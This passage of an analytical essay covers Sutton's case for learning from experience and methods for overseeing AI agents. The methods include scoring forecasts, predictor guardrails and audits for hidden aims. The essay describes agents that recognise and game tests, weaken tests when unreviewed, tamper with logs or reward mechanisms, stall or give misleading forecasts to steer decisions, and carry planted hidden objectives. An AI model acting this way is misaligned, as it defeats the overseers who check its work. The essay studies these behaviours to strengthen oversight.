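Sutton also objected that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen. Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model how a user will respond. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but denied that the answer was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model wouldn't be surprised or change if the user responded differently.

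This conflates making a forecast with learning from its failure. If a frozen model forecasts that the tests will pass, an overseer can score the forecast even though the model won't learn from the result. Developers can also supply the missing correction during training, as the methods described earlier do by training an agent to predict the page or error message that follows its action.

Sutton's point about what happens after release is stronger, because forecasts go out of date if nobody corrects them, as happened within weeks at the water-treatment plant. The premise about prediction therefore depends on the premise about learning after release.

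### Learning after release

Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that a language model's knowledge is correct because people checked it during training and then froze it. He thinks this can't work for long because of what he and Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world contains other agents, each as complex as the one trying to understand it, so no agent can hold an accurate model of everything. It has to use approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. For example, a new employee has to learn what a particular client likes, and nobody could have put that in the training data.

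The usual reply is that a language model can adapt without changing its weights. After reading the client's last 50 emails, it can write the next one in a style the client prefers. Silver and Sutton's own paper supports this reply, because it counts adapting "in-context" as a form of reinforcement learning. This weakens Sutton's claim that fixed weights prove the model isn't learning.

Javed gives an example of learning that notes in a context window might not achieve. Some people lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Relearning a skill using sight instead is a much larger change than remembering a client's preferences.

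Patel concedes most of this point. He suggests that a model could learn to use a tool for fine-tuning itself, with reinforcement learning rewarding it for teaching itself well. But he says he doesn't know whether that would work, and researchers have told him that the simplest version, fine-tuning on everything the model observes, works badly.

He also explains why rewards alone are a poor source of knowledge. If an agent gets only a pass or a fail, and passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average

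$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.01, for an episode that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Meanwhile the agent has read file listings and error messages full of information about its surroundings. Sutton's transition model would learn from all of these observations. The same gap helps explain why added predictions sped up learning in UNREAL.

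### When human text runs out

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have already used most of the high-quality human data in mathematics, coding and science, or soon will. Human data also can't contain discoveries that nobody has made, and it passes on mistakes. They say an agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms. To find the error, it would have needed to test its beliefs against the world.

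Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on artificial data is a big mistake. Any program that generates data describes a world much simpler than the real one. Javed adds that someone has to decide which artificial data is good. A company training a drone to navigate by echolocation, like a bat, would first need experts who understood echolocation well enough to simulate it.

His interviewer, Sonya Huang, mentioned self-driving cars, which some newer companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding differences between the simulation and the road, then fix them by hand. That is probably right, but it also means the method can work if a problem is valuable enough to justify the engineers' work. His argument is mainly about cost and the many smaller problems for which nobody will build a simulator.

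AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, shows that we can infer little from this premise about the best starting point. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human mathematics, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton present it as a sign that the era of experience may have begun. But The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes the same program as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning method. AlphaProof is good evidence that agents shouldn't learn only from human data, but not that they should start without it.

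### Whether a pretrained start holds an agent back

Sutton's conclusion that language models are the wrong place to start also depends on his claim that combining human knowledge with learning has always been bad in practice, though he grants that it doesn't have to be. He says this happens because people become attached to the human knowledge and neglect methods that scale with computation, but he told Patel that this psychological explanation was speculation.

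Go is the obvious test case because AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while AlphaZero used none and played better. Patel accepts this but points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman, so the human games hadn't held it back much. He borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels, which are finite but were needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Silver uses almost the same comparison to argue for leaving human data behind. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he regards human data as a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and self-teaching systems as a renewable source.

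Whether an agent needs the shortcut depends on how often it would earn a reward without it. When AlphaZero played Go against itself, one side won every game, so even random play produced a useful signal. But a coding agent that wrote random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a given 50-token program only once in every 10²⁵⁰ attempts. Even if billions of other programs also passed the tests, it would never find one. Patel is therefore convincing when he says that developers couldn't have trained a model from scratch to write whole applications by rewarding finished ones.

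Sutton would answer that an agent shouldn't start with applications. In a lecture at MIT, he showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and finding out what each could do. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he wants agents to set themselves small problems in the same way. An agent could learn a lot this way without any reward from people, but nobody has shown that such learning leads to working software.

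The baby example also shows that the two sides want to explain very different things. Patel's example is an Arctic hunter, who couldn't work out alone how to find a seal and prepare it safely, and has to copy older hunters. Sutton agrees, but thinks this kind of learning is a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the complaint that Patel was asking about science, mathematics and engineering while Sutton had infants in mind. Sutton may be right about the long run if the abilities people share with squirrels turn out to be the hard part, but developers are mostly selling the abilities he considers a small addition.

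By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, provided the model kept learning afterwards, and Sutton said prior knowledge and learning should complement each other. Patel thinks an AI with general human-level abilities will need continual learning. The remaining dispute is whether developers can add continual learning to existing models or must train new ones with different methods, as Javed believes.

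### The record at the end of 2026

Pretrained models further trained with reinforcement learning are well ahead on almost every task that people pay for. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that in late 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and was three points behind it on a similar index from Artificial Analysis. Neither index is enough to judge how useful a model is. After trying Astra for longer, he wrote in *AI #197* that it was intelligent but less useful than before in many ways, and he kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5.

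In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) reports that in late November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the best-known unsolved problems in mathematics. He also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation, five hours apart. Bauschard urges care because the claims were only days old and a person's contribution to a joint proof is hard to separate from the model's. If the proofs hold, a system that started from human text will have gone beyond it. That would count against Sutton's view that such a start imposes a ceiling, though only in a field where a system can check its own work.

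Anthropic has also warned investors about the use of AI in AI research. According to Zvi's *AI #193*, the company says in its amended S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This is weaker evidence than a measurement because it is a warning about what may happen.

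Agents trained mainly by trial and error have an impressive record. Silver and Sutton list successes in backgammon, chess, Go, poker, Stratego, several video games, handling a Rubik's cube and cooling a data centre. They acknowledge that these agents didn't progress from closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Patel raised a related objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, that DeepMind had to train MuZero separately for each game. Sutton replied that its designers had never tried to build one agent for all the games. He also said that no existing method, in language models or anywhere else, is good at making a network generalise from one situation to another.

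No agent trained mainly from experience appears to compete with language models at software or research. Sutton told his MIT audience that he couldn't yet show large-scale examples of his Oak architecture.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because most of the field abandoned this kind of research when language models took off, and Javed expects new methods to perform worse before they perform better. The record is therefore better evidence of which systems people will have to supervise over the next few years than of which approach will win in the end.

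### The companies trying the other route

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, has the most money and plans to rely on reinforcement learning instead of text. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. By early September it had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder. Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, which beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. The company had no established commercial product when it raised the money, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista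 por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026).

Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company in Toronto, is deliberately small. Javed expects to hire slowly because everyone who joins has to share an unusual view of the problem. He and Sutton previously worked at Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's company. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture* reports that they left because they wanted to rethink deep learning entirely.

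Their target of running a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts depends on better hardware as well as better algorithms. Javed admits that with present technology, just keeping that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton estimates that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will be a hundred times more efficient in ten years, so the agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today to meet the target. Javed thinks this is possible with the right algorithms, but he and Sutton haven't demonstrated it.

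Other founders share part of this outlook. Jerry Tworek, who founded Core Automation after helping develop OpenAI's reasoning models, regards continual learning as one of the last missing pieces. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is looking beyond current language models. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* also reports that many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still believe language models can advance much further.

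### Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model

Most frontier agents already combine the two routes. The table compares a typical coding agent, pretrained on text and then trained by reinforcement learning, with the conditions that Sutton and Silver set for learning from experience.

| Condition | Does the coding agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| It acts and observes the consequences | Yes, when it runs code and reads the output |
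| Its reward depends on those consequences | Yes for tests, no for ratings of unused answers |
| It learns from everything it observes | Usually not, because the reward does most of the teaching |
| It sets its own problems | Hardly, because developers supply them |
| It keeps learning throughout its life | Only within its context window |

The condition on rewards allows human feedback that reports a consequence. In Silver and Sutton's example, a person who eats a cake and says how it tasted is reporting a consequence, while an expert who rates the recipe is judging in advance. An agent trained on the expert's ratings can't discover a cake the expert would underrate. Much of the feedback that language models get is judgment in advance, although coding agents get plenty of feedback about consequences from their tests.

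Silver and Sutton propose combining several measured signals into a reward tailored to the user. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's reported satisfaction would adjust the combination over time. Each signal could also be the cumulant of a general value function, so the user could ask for a separate forecast of each. If developers of language-model agents record more of the consequences of an agent's actions to reward it, they will also collect the labels needed to train prediction heads.

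### If pretrained models stay ahead

People who favour explicit predictions would then have to fit them to language models. The forecasts would have to separate good and bad attempts at the same task, which most of those tested so far do poorly, and they could explain the agent's choices only if the agent used them. Labels would also be scarce for much of the work, because a program can test code but can't easily check whether a legal strategy or a research plan was sound. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. According to The Decoder's article on Silver and Sutton, the reasoning models of 2025 were much better than earlier models at mathematics, but not necessarily at creative tasks. Prediction heads may therefore arrive first where people can already check an agent's work most easily.

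Interpretability researchers would be studying the right kind of system, but they would have to follow an agent through long runs instead of explaining single answers, and repeat this for each new model. Overseers can now read much of a model's reasoning because it is written in ordinary language, but this useful source of evidence might be lost. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and that a system could learn a better one by trial and error. If further reinforcement learning moved language models away from reasoning in human language, overseers would depend much more on tools that read activations.

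### If continually learning agents overtake them

An agent of the kind Sutton wants would already be able to learn thousands of predictions, but it would be hard to make it keep the ones people care about. In a big world the agent can't predict everything, and it would drop predictions that didn't help it earn reward. The health assistant would keep predicting heart rate, because its reward depends on heart rate, but it might have no reason to predict whether its advice was making the user anxious about food. Designers would need to reserve some of the agent's capacity for such predictions and stop the agent from using it for anything else.

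For interpretability, the loss of human text could matter as much as the constant change. The J-lens and activation oracles both rely on the model's ability to use language, so neither would work on an agent that had never learned a language. Researchers could still use probes, but these involve guesswork and retraining. An agent that read and wrote as part of its experience would be easier to study, though its most useful concepts might still have no names.

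Oak Lab's agent could also leave investigators with less evidence, because the company wants it to learn in real time "without storing or replaying data". An owner who later wanted to know how the agent came to expect something would need to have started a separate log of its experience before the question arose.

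## Overseeing an agent by scoring its predictions

Sutton's verification principle is about what an agent can check for itself. The same idea applies to the person in charge of the agent, who has good reason to rely on its predictions only to the extent that they can verify them. They don't have to open the network to do this, so even an owner with nothing but a control panel could use the method. The argument for it has four steps:

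1. The agent commits to its predictions before it acts.
2. Someone records what happens.
3. The overseer scores the predictions against the outcomes, without needing to understand the network.
4. A good record justifies trust in further predictions of the same kind.

Sutton thought that people could check only a limited amount of knowledge themselves. Scoring lets them check more, because a program can compare a million forecasts with their outcomes. The limit is then how many outcomes anyone can measure.

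### What the record has to contain

Suppose the coding agent forecasts a 1% chance that its database migration will damage customer records. The company can easily commit the agent to this forecast by storing a dated copy where the agent can't edit it.

Recording the outcome is harder. Strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, give a forecaster the best expected score only if it states its true belief. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that these rules work only if someone observes the outcome correctly. If damage takes six months to come to light, the latest forecasts can't yet be scored reliably. And an agent that can write to the backup the company uses for comparison could make it match the damaged records. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a leading developer had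 already seen one model try, unsuccessfully, to take control of its own reward mechanism. An agent that gains from good scores has a similar reason to tamper with the log.

The scoring program also has to measure what the overseer means by "damage". If it only counts missing rows, it won't detect that every phone number has lost its leading zero. The agent could then score very well and still be bad at predicting the damage the overseer cares about.

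Someone also has to ask about the right risks. A good record of predicting data loss is no evidence about whether a migration will expose customers' addresses. The company could have the agent answer hundreds of questions and decide afterwards which outcomes to measure, so that the agent can't be careful only about the answers that will be checked. But this doesn't help with a risk that nobody asked about.

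The last step assumes that new cases resemble the scored ones. If the agent keeps learning, part of its record comes from earlier versions of it. Forecasts further ahead may also be less reliable. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models predicted safety violations in recorded agent runs. Their predictions about later actions were much less reliable than those about the next one. A good record on single commands therefore doesn't justify trusting a forecast about the whole migration.

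They also found that models with fairly high accuracy could miss many of the risky actions. This happens easily when most actions are safe. If 20 actions in 1,000 are harmful, a predictor that labels every action safe is 98% accurate.

### How many clean trials a rare harm requires

Suppose each migration has a probability *p* of destroying the database. The chance of *n* independent migrations without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p* after a clean record, we look for the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

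$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 3%. The company needs about 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. Even 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a company that runs 50,000 migrations a year could lose 50 databases.

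The Brier score is of little use here. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the agent forecasts 1 in 10,000, its expected score is worse than that of a correct forecast by only 0.0009², which is less than one millionth. The overseer would do better to compare the sum of the agent's forecasts with the number of disasters. Over 3,000 migrations, the forecasts add up to 0.3 disasters, while about three will happen.

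The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 migrations cover 50 database layouts, with 60 runs each, and the agent either always handles a layout safely or always destroys it. The company then has only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%.

An agent that can tell tests from real use weakens the bound further. Let *f* be its failure rate in real use, and suppose it recognises a share *d* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it treats the other tests like real work, its failure rate in testing is (1 − *d*)*f*, so after *n* clean tests the bound becomes

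$$f \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-d)}$$

If the agent recognises 99% of the tests, 3,000 trials without a failure give only as much evidence as 30, and the agent could still fail 10% of the time in real use. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests can bound its failure rate. The overseer doesn't know *d*, so they can't correct for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did recognise many of Anthropic's tests, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

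Testing can mislead even if the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested. In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and testing but different behaviour in use. The company can avoid both problems by scoring forecasts from real work, but then any failure has real consequences. These may be acceptable if a delivery is late, but not if a database is destroyed.

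### When the agent can make its forecast come true

An agent that forecasts its own work partly controls the outcomes. This can be useful. If it forecasts that it won't touch files outside its folder and then avoids them to protect its score, the forecast works like a promise. But it could also forecast that a job will take an hour, then finish in 20 minutes and wait until the hour is up. An agent might even gain by failing predictably, as with Hathidara's reward.

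A forecast can also change the outcome through the people who read it. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a probability *p*, the actual chance of a run is

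$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The forecast matches the chance it produces at three points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. These are called fixed points. We can work out the Brier score that the AI should expect from several forecasts:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.240 |
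| 0.9 | 90% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by forecasting that a bank run is certain, because publishing that forecast makes a run almost certain. A published forecast of 10% would also have been accurate, and the bank would probably have survived. A forecaster normally can't affect how uncertain the outcome is, but this AI can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

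Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. Under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but accuracy then matters exponentially more in some parts of the scale than in others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

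Another remedy is to have the forecaster learn by treating outcomes as fixed data and moving its forecast towards them, instead of choosing the forecast with the best expected score. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0.5 produces a 47.6% chance of a run, lowers its forecast to match, and eventually settles at 0.1. One that starts at 0.7 settles at 0.9. Both end up accurate and neither is trying to cause a run, but the chance of a run still depends on where the forecaster started.

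*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways the problem could still arise in ordinary training on past data, even though that training has this form. For example, developers might keep using whichever models score best, or a capable model might learn to search for the forecast that will score best.

### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a simplified epidemic as an example. Officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 1/2, and distancing always works. A high forecast leads to few cases and a low one to many, so no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases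 without distancing and few with it. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision.

The coding agent could likewise forecast a 30% chance of damage if it migrates the database now and a 2% chance if it tidies the data first. If the company has the agent tidy first, it can score the 2% forecast, but it never finds out whether the 30% forecast was right.

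This gives the agent an opportunity to mislead. Suppose plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 25% of the time, and the company picks the plan with the higher forecast. The company scores the agent by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so scores closer to 0 are better. If the agent is honest, the company picks plan A and the agent's expected score is −0.69. If the agent says that plan A has only a 20% chance, the company picks plan B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because plan B's outcome is easier to predict. The company never tries plan A, so it can't score the false forecast. Hudson takes these numbers from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always picks the best-looking action.

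The agent may also care about the decision itself. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) gives the example of a climate scientist with ties to construction companies, who might exaggerate the risk of extreme weather to encourage spending on flood barriers. A coding agent that earns reward for completing migrations has a similar reason to understate the risk of damage.

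Chen and colleagues' remedy is to pick actions partly at random and divide each score by the probability of picking that action. If the company picks plan B one time in ten, a forecast about plan B counts ten times as much when it is scored. On average, every forecast then counts equally, and the agent gains nothing by steering the decision. But they prove that the company must give every action some chance, including terrible ones. Even a one in a thousand chance of wiping a live database is too much risk to take to check a forecast about wiping it. For software, it is often better to run both plans on copies of the database and score both forecasts, but hospitals and power stations can't test plans on copies of their patients or turbines.

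Hudson proposes having two forecasters compete, each scored on its own result minus the other's. If plan B is easier to predict, both benefit equally and the advantage cancels out. Suppose the company believes the more optimistic forecast for each plan. If one forecaster gives plan A a 20% chance and the other honestly gives it 50%, the company picks plan A and the dishonest forecaster can expect to score 0.22 less than the other. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to steer the decision if both forecasters know the true probabilities. The method also worked in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. But it doesn't ensure accurate forecasts about actions nobody takes, and two copies of the same model may make the same mistake.

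Boeken and colleagues suggest estimating the forecast's error directly, so that an agent gets no credit for choosing a predictable action. For a yes-or-no question, the company could run the chosen plan twice under the same conditions and get outcomes *o*₁ and *o*₂. On average, the product (*p* − *o*₁)(*p* − *o*₂) equals the squared gap between the forecast *p* and the true probability. An honest agent expects a penalty of 0 for either plan, so it has no reason to prefer the predictable one. But this too requires a situation the company can repeat.

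### Asking a separate predictor

The company could instead have a separate system make the forecasts. In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the chance is too high.

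A predictor that doesn't perform the migration can't stall to make its time estimate come true, and it has no task reward to protect. It can still influence events through the people and programs that use its forecasts. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to remove any incentive for this with what they call consequence-invariant training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training rewards it for the effects of its forecasts. Developers can use later observations only in a new training run. Unlike Sutton's agent, the predictor learns nothing between runs, so its knowledge could go out of date.

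Bengio and colleagues also separate claims from facts in their training data. The data might record that an engineer said the backup was complete, and the predictor has to estimate whether it was. An overseer would ask whether the backup was complete, not what an engineer would say about it. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating human opinion, the problem that Christiano and colleagues raised with their human simulator. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved this problem, because a network could contain beliefs that its output never expresses.

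Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose forecasts would let serious harm past the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If one in a billion predictors were dangerous and training made them a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small, since a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions and nothing in training rewards that. The argument is plausible, but how reassuring the theorem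 is depends on the estimates used for both quantities.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, which may be the more common danger for a company's database. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for separating claims from facts but don't yet have a finished algorithm, so the progress since 2025 is mainly theoretical.

Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler version of the guardrail with ordinary language models. They had a second copy of the agent's model predict the consequences of each action, and sent the action back for revision if the predicted consequences were risky. The table shows scores out of 100 on office-style digital tasks.

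| Agent's model | Safety, no guardrail | Safety, guardrail | Completion, no guardrail | Completion, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four models, but the guardrail used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose only for Gemini. Qwen showed the same trade-off between safety and completion when a different model made its predictions, so changing the predictor isn't enough by itself to avoid the trade-off. Some of the safety gains remained even with corrupted predictions. The guardrail may therefore help partly by making the agent reconsider, so fewer accidents don't prove that a company's predictor is accurate.

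A separate predictor also lacks some of the agent's knowledge. Suppose the coding agent plans to run a clean-up script ten steps from now. The predictor sees only the next command, which looks harmless. The company could require the agent to submit its whole plan, but the predictor would then depend on the agent to describe the plan honestly and stick to it. The predictor could read the agent's activations instead, but someone would first have to work out what they represent. The missing knowledge may matter little for questions about an agent's general habits, since current models have shown little advantage in predicting themselves. It probably matters more for plans the agent formed during the current run and hasn't written down.

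Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a further objection, that a company with such a predictor would seem to have no reason to use the untrusted agent. One answer is that judging a proposed migration can be much easier than designing one, so a predictor might be able to judge the agent's work without being able to replace the agent. But that won't hold for every task, and an agent that wanted to get past the guardrail would look for the exceptions.

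A predictor that knows less than the agent should at least report how unsure it is. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests using a range of probabilities for harm instead of a single number, and basing the decision to go ahead, refuse or defer on the upper end. If the predictor puts the risk of damage between 0.1% and 5%, the company could defer the migration and try it on a copy. It could do the same whenever the agent's and the predictor's forecasts differ widely, and the result would count towards both track records.

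## Detecting hidden aims and deception

An agent can forecast accurately and still pursue something its owner doesn't want. An overseer can learn from its forecasts what it expects each action to cause. But its choice of action also depends on which results it prefers, and two agents with identical forecasts can have different preferences.

### Same forecasts, different aims

Suppose two coding agents are each migrating a database, and one test keeps failing. Each agent can repair the migration script or weaken the test so that it passes. Both make the same well-calibrated forecasts.

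| Situation | Action | Chance the company accepts the work | Chance every record survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will review the changes | Repair the script | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Someone will review the changes | Weaken the test | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Nobody will review the changes | Repair the script | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Nobody will review the changes | Weaken the test | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Agent A wants the records to survive, so it repairs the script whether or not anyone will review the changes. Agent B wants the company to accept its work, so it repairs the script when someone will review the changes and weakens the test when nobody will. An overseer who only scores forecasts or only sees reviewed work can't tell the two agents apart.

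The forecasts become more useful when the overseer can combine them with the right choices. Suppose an agent gives a weight *w* to acceptance and 1 − *w* to the records. With no review, weakening the test raises the chance of acceptance by 0.19 and lowers the chance that every record survives by 0.35. The agent therefore weakens the test if

$$0.19\,w > 0.35\,(1-w)$$

which is true when *w* is above about 0.65. A single unreviewed choice shows which side of 0.65 the agent is on. When someone will review the changes, repairing the script is better on both counts, so even a thousand reviewed choices would reveal nothing about *w*.

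If B were an embedded self-prediction agent, the overseer wouldn't have to wait for an unreviewed choice, because even in a reviewed migration B's explanation would show that it repaired the script only to gain acceptance. This works only if people included acceptance among B's cumulants and the forecasts carry no hidden information.

The company could instead add a prediction head that forecasts whether the agent will weaken a test when nobody reviews its work. The agent doesn't choose this output the way it chooses a typed answer, so lying would be harder. But training the head requires labels from work that the agent believed nobody would review. The company could get these labels by inspecting a random sample of that work later.

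An interpretability researcher would look for B's representation of whether anyone will review its work, then change it to "not reviewed". If B started weakening tests, the overseer would learn about its aim while still reviewing all of its real work. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they subtracted the direction associated with being tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researcher would first have to guess that B's behaviour depends on review.

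### Carlsmith's three routes to transparency

The company can leave a few migrations unreviewed and see what happens. It can't do this with the most dangerous actions, such as disabling safety controls. Developers therefore have to infer from safe tests how an AI system will behave when it has a real chance to cause a catastrophe, and they can't try again if they are wrong. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considers this the central difficulty in controlling a system's motives. As systems become more capable, more situations give them a chance to cause a catastrophe, so fewer tests are safe.

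The inference isn't hopeless. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. He also expects a lot from studying AI behaviour, because researchers can run far more experiments on an AI system than on a person, at computer speed. But a system that wants to mislead them can behave well in every test it recognises. He therefore wants tools that make the system's thinking more visible, and he distinguishes three approaches:

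- open agency, which builds more transparent agents out of components that are still opaque;
- interpretability, which makes the networks themselves less opaque;
- new paradigm, which replaces machine learning with a kind of AI that is easier to understand.

The embedded self-prediction agent fits open agency well because its decisions depend on readable predictions. An agent with a prediction head that its policy doesn't use fits less well.

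Sutton's agent isn't a new paradigm in Carlsmith's terms because, although Sutton wants to replace language models, it would still consist largely of learned networks. It also doesn't fit open agency if its parts communicate through features that nobody can name. Carlsmith warns that superhuman systems may think in concepts people can't understand, which would limit interpretability too.

### Searching for an aim that someone planted

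Researchers can test their methods by giving a model a hidden aim and asking other people to find it. Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the models that score responses during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits.

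Four teams who didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model then looked for anything worrying about it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and didn't find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

The game is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from reading activations. The aim came from documents that described it, so someone who searched the training data could find it. An aim that develops because training happens to reward it might not appear in any document.

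AuditBench, a benchmark from 2026, tests this on a larger scale. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country, and won't admit to it when asked. A language model acting as investigator examined them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools in which another model wrote varied prompts for the model under investigation. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but less, and several tools that worked well alone didn't make the investigator more successful. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to detect than those that had learned it from examples. The 2025 game may therefore have been easier than a search for an aim that training produced by accident.

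In both cases somebody knew the answer. A developer who audits a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so false alarms matter as well as successes. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit flags 75% of these and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 models, the audit would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag 495, so only 13% of the flagged models would have such an aim. A clean result would lower the chance of a hidden aim from 1% to about 0.3%. The auditing game couldn't measure the rate of false alarms because it had one model and four teams.

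### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers now use some of these methods on models they are about to release, and report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the safety tests run on it. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

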